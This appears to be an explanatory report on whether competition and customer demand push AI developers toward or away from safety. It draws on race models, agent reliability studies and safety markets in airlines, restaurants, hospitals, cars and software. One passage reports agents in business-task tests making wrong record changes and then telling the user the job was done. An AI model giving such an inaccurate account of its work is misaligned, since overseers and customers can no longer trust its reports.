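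When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She and her colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer when there are few firms.

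*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the developers' combined performance. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get nothing, unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer takes a loss. In this model, cheaper computing power makes the race safer only if a developer that doubled its spending on both safety and performance would end up with a safer system.

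In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen explains that safety tends to be highest when one developer is far ahead and can take its time. It is lower when developers are evenly matched, and can be especially low when one has a small lead that the others might close by skimping on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified AI race. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe development.

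Gan estimates the length and risk of a race between three AI developers that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each developer could spend on capability research, the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. Requiring each developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to 54 percent.

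These figures are weaker evidence about real developers than they seem. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from someone else's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the developers would race at that speed. The calculation therefore shows what could drive such a race, not that one will happen. It also gives customers no influence, by design. They use some of the computing power, but their business does not count in what the developers try to maximise.

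### When a safety breakthrough leaves the risk unchanged

A breakthrough that makes every developer's system safer can fail to make a race safer. Users can explore this problem in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains that each developer can offset the safety gain by building a more powerful system, and fears that its rivals will do so first. Trammell's single-developer model also includes this offsetting, but not the fear of rivals.

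A small calculation shows how this works. It combines Jensen and colleagues' rule for winning with Trammell's formula for the chance of avoiding disaster, exp(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety work. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, that the prize is the same however capable the winning system is, and that there are N identical developers. Each then chooses:

C = S × (N − 1)/N

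With N developers, the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−(N − 1)/N), which is 61 percent with two developers, 51 percent with three and 41 percent with ten. Again, the chance does not depend on S, however many rivals there are. A developer with no rivals would choose the least capable system that could claim the prize, because in this example capability is useful only for winning.

More developers mean more risk because each gains proportionally more from a small improvement in performance, and will accept more danger to get it. Against one equal rival, a 10 percent improvement raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent, a proportional gain of about 5 percent. Against nine equal rivals, the same improvement raises the chance from 10 to 10.9 percent, a proportional gain of about 9 percent.

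As in Trammell's version with a limit on useful capability, developers stop spending safety gains on performance once they reach a level of performance they cannot practically exceed. Suppose that three developers cannot raise C above 10. If S doubles from 6 to 12, they raise C from 4 to 8 and the chance of avoiding disaster stays at 51 percent. If S doubles again to 24, they would raise C to 16 but have to stop at 10, so the chance rises to 66 percent. Another doubling of S raises it to 81 percent. Modeling Cooperation concludes that when developers are holding back somewhat, only very large safety improvements are sure to help.

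Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could even raise total risk, but considers this very unlikely because it requires restrictive assumptions. It also expects competition to make offsetting worse for AI than for seat belts or bicycle helmets.

### Why the answers differ

The two groups of models make different assumptions about what a delay costs. Suppose a developer with sales of 2 billion dollars a month is considering another month of testing before it releases an AI model. The testing would make the AI model more dependable and raise sales by 3 percent for a year, which is worth 720 million dollars. Releasing a month later would cost 300 million in sales, so the developer would gain a net 420 million by waiting.

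Now suppose that its managers also believe the first company to reach some future level of AI will gain 200 billion dollars. If a month's delay lowers their chance of being first by one percentage point, it costs them an expected 2 billion, and the testing no longer pays. A drop of about a fifth of a percentage point would cancel the 420 million. Customers still lose as much from errors, so demand for reliability still gives the developer a reason to wait, but the expected loss from delay is larger.

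The models also differ on who bears the losses from an accident. In Tsoy's market, an agency bears the losses from its own accidents and can reduce those accidents through its own efforts. In a race, each developer bears part of the losses from a disaster that any of them could cause, and being careful doesn't protect it from a careless rival.

Jensen and colleagues allow for a case between the two. They use the term "safety tax" for the performance a developer must give up to make its system safe, and note that the tax may disappear where the market rewards only safe systems. Few people would buy a self-driving car that drives well but often crashes, so safety helps the car compete. Even then, a manufacturer that lets the car drive on city streets as well as motorways must do more safety work to keep the risk the same. Buyers may insist on safety for each use and still reward the company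 that is first to offer a more demanding use.

### Which kind of competition developers face today

Businesses that use AI for routine work are much like Tsoy's travel agencies, because they buy continually and bear some of the cost of errors. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so a dissatisfied customer can cut its spending without formally leaving. In Tsoy's model, however, a developer that charges for usage does less safety work than it would if it charged by subscription.

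A developer that falls behind for a few months does not lose everything either, unlike in the simplest race models, because the market for existing AI systems has room for more than one winner. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter, to 16.8 billion dollars.

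The race models fit better when developers decide how fast to build the next generation of AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it cannot. A developer that believes this is competing for a prize, even if the prize turns out not to exist. Gan reports that one leading developer's 2026 accounts put at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power toward something other than serving paying customers, though some of that may pay for safety research or internal use.

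Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any leading developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The passage appears in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Researchers disagree about whether one developer could slow such a race by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, which may leave them all better off. In Gan's model, the rivals slow only part of the way, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer. Anthropic seems closer to Gan's view. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company will slow the development of more capable AI only if the whole industry does.

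The same company faces both kinds of competition, and its existing customers can add to the pressure to race. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029. Many of these costs are fixed, while Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and NDTV Profit notes that the company could run short of cash if it grows more slowly than it expects. Keeping its present customers satisfied may therefore not be enough to cover these commitments. Anthropic needs customers to use its models much more, which gives it a reason to release more capable models quickly if it thinks they will increase usage.

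## How much of an AI system's safety can a buyer see?

A buyer who checks an AI system's work can learn its ordinary error rate within weeks, but learning how often it causes a disaster could take longer than the product stays on the market.

### How many trials a buyer would need

Suppose a system fails at random with probability p on each task. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, a buyer needs enough clean tasks to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

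n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If the system fails once during the trial, the first figure rises from 300 to about 470. A company that gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a day needs ten months without a failure to reach 300,000. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, and the company has to start counting again.

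*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Test flights cannot confirm a rate that low, so aviation engineers also classify the ways a system can fail and estimate how likely each one is. A company buying access to an AI model cannot do the same, because even the model's developer does not understand it well enough.

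The arithmetic also assumes that the buyer notices every failure. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. They checked the company's records at the end of each task instead of trusting the agent's last message. In about a tenth of the failures, averaged across 14 models, the agent had made a change that went through but was wrong. For example, it might have updated another customer's record and then reported that the job was done. A buyer who reads only the agent's reports will think the system is more reliable than it is.

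### Failures that every customer shares

The formula assumes that each task's outcome is independent of the others. But customers of the same model are exposed to the same flaws, and some cause trouble only under conditions that reach everyone at once, such as a faulty update or a new trick that criminals share online.

Suppose a model works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when it fails for everybody. A buyer who runs 100 tasks a day for a month will probably see no failures, but those 3,000 clean tasks are only 30 days of evidence about bad days. Ruling out one bad day in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, however many tasks the buyer runs each day. Asking other customers doesn't help much, because they used the model on the same 30 days.

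There is some evidence that models fail in fixed ways. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* covers tasks that a GPT or Claude model passes on some runs and fails on others. In about 74 percent of these cases, all the failed runs got the same detail wrong in the same way. Four Chinese models also failed in much the same way as one generation of Claude models, so a buyer that switches developers may keep the same weakness. However, Toloka sells data and testing services to AI companies, and these figures come from its own blog.

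### What happens to quality that buyers cannot check

Economists classify product qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay from qualities they discover through use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added qualities that buyers may never be able to judge, such as whether a car needed the repair the mechanic charged for. A buyer can check an AI model's price and speed in advance and learn its ordinary error rate through use, but may never learn its risk of rare, severe failures.

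George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose a safe AI system is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $92 to supply, while a careless one is worth $80 and costs $75. Buyers who cannot tell them apart, and who think half the systems on sale are safe, will pay $90. The safe developer loses $2 on each sale, so it leaves the market or becomes careless too. Only careless systems remain, and the price falls to $80. Buyers would have paid $20 more for a system they knew was safe, and supplying one costs only $17 more, but developers cannot prove that their systems are safe.

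Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market know which cars are bad. When buyers can't judge quality themselves, the usual remedy is a guarantee, which a seller can offer cheaply if it knows the product is sound. This remedy is harder to apply to AI because a developer often doesn't know how likely its system is to cause a rare disaster, and so will struggle to price a guarantee against one.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem with workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When workers must divide their attention between duties, a larger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. If workers have no preference between the duties, even a small reward can draw all their effort to the measured ones.

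When customers reward AI developers for visible reliability, they can draw engineers away from risks that customers can't see. Engineers might spend less time studying how criminals could misuse the model and more time reducing invoice errors, unless the same work reduces both kinds of risk. An employer can avoid this problem by paying a fixed salary, but customers can't, because each of them buys whichever model makes fewer errors in its own trial.

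### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure what an average success rate leaves out. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it asks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and other resources |
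| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of violations |

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

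Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail 20 percent of the time. After each attempt, the model rated its own confidence. Another AI model then checked the record for broken rules.

For a task that an agent completes with success rate p̂ (the share of its attempts that succeed), outcome consistency is:

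consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because the result is the same every time. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, can therefore be fairly high for a poor product. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that early model a reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench, although it completed only 20.5 percent of the tasks.

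### Small gains in reliability

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Models handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone reworded the instructions.

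Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, improved. On the GAIA benchmark, however, models' stated confidence became no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A deployer needs both, because if a model accurately reports that it is right 80 percent of the time but can't indicate which tasks it got wrong, staff still have to check all of its work.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of the violations were not very serious. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. This supports the optimists, since customers can see an incorrect refund and complain. But each model made only 130 standard attempts at τ-bench, spread over just 26 tasks. Even 130 independent tasks without a violation would only rule out violation rates above about 2 percent, and repeated attempts at the same tasks are weaker evidence.

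Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a similar problem:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that does something disastrous (severity 1) in 1 percent of tasks. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell which agent might delete its customer database.

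Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Reliability also depends heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

The tracker also describes mistakes that the team has since corrected. The original formula gave a consistency of zero to any task with mixed results, and agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites. A buyer who relied on the earlier scores would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

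### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The Princeton results stop at mid-2026, but newer tests cover some of the later models. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times.

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks completed on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |

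A company that tried each task once would probably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but Astra is more than twice as likely to suit a company that needs the same job done correctly every day.

The size of the gap varies across other tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which has 467 tasks, requiring success on all five attempts lowered the leading models' scores by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points and one smaller model's score by 26 points. So the gap may be small for the best models on work they have nearly mastered.

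A simple trial may also be a better guide than the example of Sol and Astra suggests. *OpenGameEval* (2026) ranked models by how often they succeeded on one attempt and by how often they succeeded on all five attempts, and the two rankings were very similar. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) likewise found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Buyers who choose the more capable model will therefore often get the more consistent one, although neither test covers rare disasters.

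Combining products can make reliability harder to judge. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study that linked three medical AI tools. Accuracy was 90 percent for the tool that read mammograms, 85 percent for the one that transcribed doctors' notes and 97 percent for the one that made diagnoses. Together they reached only 74 percent, which equals the three figures multiplied.

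METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares capability and dependability in another way. It measures each task by how long it would take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, this 50 percent time horizon is about 12 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is roughly one hour.

Few customers would let an unsupervised system make payments if it failed one time in five. METR finds its horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If we extend the curve through those two points to a 99 percent success rate, the horizon shrinks to about 11 seconds. That figure is far too uncertain to take literally, but it shows that a buyer who needs near-perfect work can learn little from a 12-hour horizon.

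METR has few very long tasks, so its 12-hour horizon estimate has a wide margin of error. An 80 percent success rate could also mean either that the model always fails on a fifth of the tasks or that it occasionally fails on all of them. A deployer could keep the model away from tasks it always fails, but would have to check every result if the failures were random.

### Weak demand or a hard technical problem?

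Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether reliability improved slowly because customers were not paying for it or because developers did not know how to provide it. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, which suggests to them that developers trained models for both. Consistency and discrimination improved little. They may be harder to train for, or developers may not have tried yet.

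Demand for reliability may have been weak because many customers use AI as an assistant and check its work. Coding assistants became popular despite frequent mistakes because users check the output. But Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. People can complain about mistakes and still buy the more capable product, so the study doesn't show how much they would pay for reliability.

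There are also technical obstacles to making models consistent. Even when researchers turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers, tiny rounding differences and changes in server load can alter the result. Training a model to give the same answer each time may also make it less likely to explore new solutions. All three companies' models had similar reliability, which could be due to a shared technical limit or to the companies having similar customers.

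In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that for important unsupervised work, reliability remains a separate concern until accuracy reaches 99.9 to 99.999 percent. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. They acknowledge that extending the recent trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they do not expect progress to continue that way. Even if it did, a buyer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to confirm 99.999 percent accuracy.

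The results from Li and colleagues make the technical explanation less convincing. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, average success on a single run rose by about a quarter, while the share of tasks completed on all 20 runs roughly quadrupled. Consistency can therefore improve quickly, at least on routine business tasks. The figures don't show whether OpenAI was responding to customers or whether the improvement was a by-product of other work.

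This progress may not extend to the failures that customers share. Toloka reports that newer models fix many intermittent errors, but that 93 to 99 percent of the tasks a model always fails remain unsolved after an upgrade. If that holds more widely, customers will see a more consistent product and may trust it with more, even though it still fails nearly all the tasks it always failed before.

### What outsiders can tell a buyer

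Expert testers can learn about rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one task in 10,000, and the system handles it badly one time in ten. The system causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks, and an ordinary buyer would need about 300,000 trials to rule out a rate that high. Testers who create the dangerous situation every time need only about 30 trials. This method works only for dangers the testers think of, and only if the system behaves in tests as it does in real use.

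Developers publish some results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The cards give buyers far more information than a trial could, but each developer chooses most of the tests and decides what to disclose. Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute are more credible, though they usually depend on developers for early access to models.

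Public indices condense this information into scores that buyers could compare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, grades how much AI companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control much more powerful AI.

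These scores measure what companies disclose and how they manage risk, not how often a product will cause a disaster, and a company can be open about a dangerous system. There is also little public evidence that businesses use these scores to choose AI models, whereas some other industries have long records of how customers respond to published safety ratings.

A bank could instead write its own requirements, and an insurer could ask for similar tests before offering cover. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set a minimum result for each measure before they run an agent, and report each measure separately so that a good average cannot hide a bad result. It also recommends counting the prohibited actions that an agent attempts but other software blocks. These near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. If the software stops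 999 out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the bank will see about 999 blocked attempts for each one that succeeds.

This is still a proposal, and like any fixed minimum standard, it would not by itself make a developer keep its safety gains.

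## Have customers in other industries paid for safety?

Customers in other industries have sometimes paid for safety when they could read a simple grade before buying, but much less often when they had to judge safety from rare disasters. But a seller can improve the grade without making anyone safer.

### Airlines after a crash

Passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance the way they can judge its punctuality, and its crashes, though public, are too rare to reveal much. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, which on average each had a fatal accident about once every six years. If one airline had been twice as safe as another, passengers would have needed decades of records to notice.

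Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but cannot insure against losing customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, therefore tested whether passengers avoid an airline after a crash by comparing its actual traffic with an estimate of its normal traffic. They found almost no effect between 1960 and 1977. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, after the US government had stopped controlling fares and routes, the loss over four months added up to 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic. Most of the loss came in the first two months, and the estimates were barely distinguishable from chance.

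Investors reacted mildly too. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a survey of the research, reports that Borenstein and Zimmerman found that, in 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day. Market value fell by an average of about $12 million, while the traffic estimates for the 13 later accidents imply lost revenue of more than $100 million per accident. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the traffic estimate is very uncertain.

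Rival airlines gained few passengers, if any, after a crash. Taken literally, this means that most people who avoided the airline that crashed stayed at home, which Rose finds implausible. If they did, a careful airline would gain little or nothing from a careless rival's crash.

Some of the financial penalty also did not come from passengers. Rose describes a study by Mitchell and Maloney in which higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the fall in market value after crashes that involved pilot error. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that even large falls in share prices give airlines a direct motive to improve. They attribute the falls to investors using airline shares for short-term trading.

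Passengers also seem to forget quickly which aircraft crashed. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 percent of its market value within four days, and a similar amount when the US safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, grounded every DC-10. Yet a comparison of 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash found no consistent change in travellers' behaviour. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one passenger in three avoided the aircraft for the first two weeks, but by eight weeks after the crash bookings were within 10 percent of their earlier level. McDonnell Douglas's shares did not fall noticeably after the 1989 crash, so investors in 1979 may have worried more about what the regulator would do than about losing passengers.

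Travellers may be more selective now. The Cato Institute (2024) reported that record numbers of travellers were changing their itineraries to avoid Boeing aircraft, and that Airbus had nearly 62 percent of the market for narrow-body airliners. But airlines choose those aircraft, often years in advance, so the market share is weak evidence of what passengers want.

Rose warns against concluding too much from passengers' weak reactions to crashes. Passengers do not expect an airline to have no accidents, so one crash may give them little reason to change their opinion of it. They might still abandon an airline they caught neglecting safety, and fear of that may be keeping airlines careful. Passengers might equally be failing to notice safety differences that matter. Studies of crashes cannot show which explanation is right. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines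 rarely compete openly on safety, so passengers seldom get a chance to show that they would pay for it.

### Did airlines keep their safety gains?

On US domestic jets, a passenger's risk of death fell by about two thirds, from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Passenger numbers on the largest airlines grew by 6.6 percent a year between 1975 and 1985. At that rate, traffic would have grown by about two thirds between the midpoints of the two periods, and expected deaths would still have fallen by about 44 percent. If the safety gain had caused all the extra flying, that flying would have offset 34 percent of the gain. But cheaper tickets caused much of the growth, so the offset was probably considerably smaller. Some of the new passengers would otherwise have driven, which was more dangerous.

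The reaction to crashes looks too weak to explain why so much of the gain lasted. Regulation probably explains part of it. In the late 1970s the FAA required commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, to improve their maintenance and their pilots' training. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents.

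Airlines' safety also varied with their finances. In Rose's data, airlines with profit margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link remained when she compared each airline only with its own average, so good managers who achieve both profits and safety cannot be the whole explanation. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines and unclear among the largest, which may face closer inspection or find it easier to raise money.

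A later study of 133 US airlines complicates this picture. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents between 1990 and 2007 were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. Each 10 percent deviation from the goal, above or below, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. If that is right, companies may be most tempted to economise on safety when they are close to meeting a target.

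### Restaurants with a letter in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results on the door. From January 1998 the county gave every restaurant a grade card after its next hygiene inspection, with A for a score of 90 or more, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others left the choice to the owner for a time.

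Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspection scores with tax records of revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants were given hygiene grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The gain from an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant.

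Inspection scores also rose, by 5.3 percent where display was compulsory and 3.9 percent where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had become safer. The result became a standard argument for simple public grades, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted them for restaurants.

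Later research did not support that finding. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader extended the hospital records from five years to 26 in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grade cards arrived, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. The original method showed the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not introduced grades. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with these counties and corrected the statistical model, the benefit disappeared.

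Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California is not statistically significant, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for this effect and found no significant evidence of it.

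The cards may still have worked. Jin and Leslie counted only 910 hospital admissions for foodborne illness in California in 1999, and a few outbreaks can cause most of the cases in a year. Ho and colleagues conclude in a working-paper version that better research designs cannot reliably detect even a substantial effect. Since researchers with a whole state's hospital records could not establish whether a popular safety grade had prevented serious illness, nobody can say how much of any safety gain the restaurants kept.

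The revenue results are less in doubt, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them and offer no evidence against them. Evidence from San Francisco, where the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores, also gives them some support. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another.

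However, a restaurant gets a better grade only when its score crosses a threshold. By the end of 1998 about 70 percent of Los Angeles restaurants scored above 90, and a restaurant with 91 could not earn a better card by reaching 99. Grades can also become less informative over time. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project summarises his findings as grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistency between inspectors in New York.

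### Heart surgeons who could choose their patients

A seller trying to raise its grade can do more harm when it controls what goes into the grade. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart-bypass operations so patients and their doctors could compare hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the death rates were published.

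The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but surgeons also became more likely to operate on healthier patients, who were less likely to worsen their reported results. Costs rose and health outcomes worsened overall, particularly for the sickest patients. Ho and colleagues cite the study as evidence that publishing information can reduce welfare. The study covers only the first few years, so it cannot show whether hospitals later adapted in better ways.

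Suppose a hospital operates on 90 patients with a 1 percent risk of death and 10 with a 20 percent risk. On average, 2.9 percent of its patients will die. If it turns away the 10 high-risk patients, its death rate drops to 1 percent without any surgeon becoming more skilful. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can spot dangers that the adjustment misses.

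In this case the sellers put part of their effort into the score, and some patients faced more risk than before. In other cases, customers may barely react to scores. Ho and colleagues also mention a nursing home study in which report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes, but the effect was minimal.

### Cars that passed the test

Serious crashes are rare, and a driver may never have one, but a testing laboratory can stage the same crash for every new model and publish the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports that drivers of cars with its best rating in an older frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. The rating therefore appears to reflect real differences in safety, although drivers who buy safer cars may also differ in other ways.

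In 2012 the institute added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened many of their designs. But in 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had the best rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had reinforced the tested side more than the other.

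The speed of the redesigns suggests that manufacturers expected ratings to affect sales. Showing that buyers paid for safety is harder, because a redesign usually changes a car's price, looks and equipment too. Researchers still disagree about whether drivers then offset the added protection by driving faster, the question Peltzman raised.

Ratings also did more for car buyers than for the people their cars might hit. Euro NCAP, the European testing programme, has checked how badly cars injure pedestrians since it began in 1997. For years it published those results separately, and many cars that protected their occupants well did poorly on pedestrian protection. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of each car's overall rating, so manufacturers that wanted the maximum five stars could no longer ignore it.

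### Software that fails everywhere at once

Business software is the closest of these industries to AI, and in 2001 it had no equivalent of a crash test. That year, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that buyers cannot tell secure products from insecure ones and so will not pay more for a seller's claim to be secure. Sellers also want to reach the market early, because customers who have built their work around one product find it hard to leave. Releasing first and adding security later can therefore be more profitable.

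Anderson also pointed out that attackers have an advantage over the people who test software. Suppose a product contains a million flaws, and its maker finds and repairs 10,000 of them. An attacker needs to find only one, and if both search at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the maker missed it.

Anderson's paper uses economic theory and does not measure what buyers did. A more recent example is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Customers could hardly have missed the failure or its cause, and many of them bore the cost.

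Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. For the quarter that ended in October 2024, the company reported retaining about 97 percent of its existing subscription revenue, not counting new purchases by those customers. Its annual recurring revenue was about $4 billion, 27 percent higher than a year earlier. CrowdStrike had offered customers extra products and more time on their contracts as compensation. Many also had unexpired contracts, and replacing security software across a large company is slow and risky.

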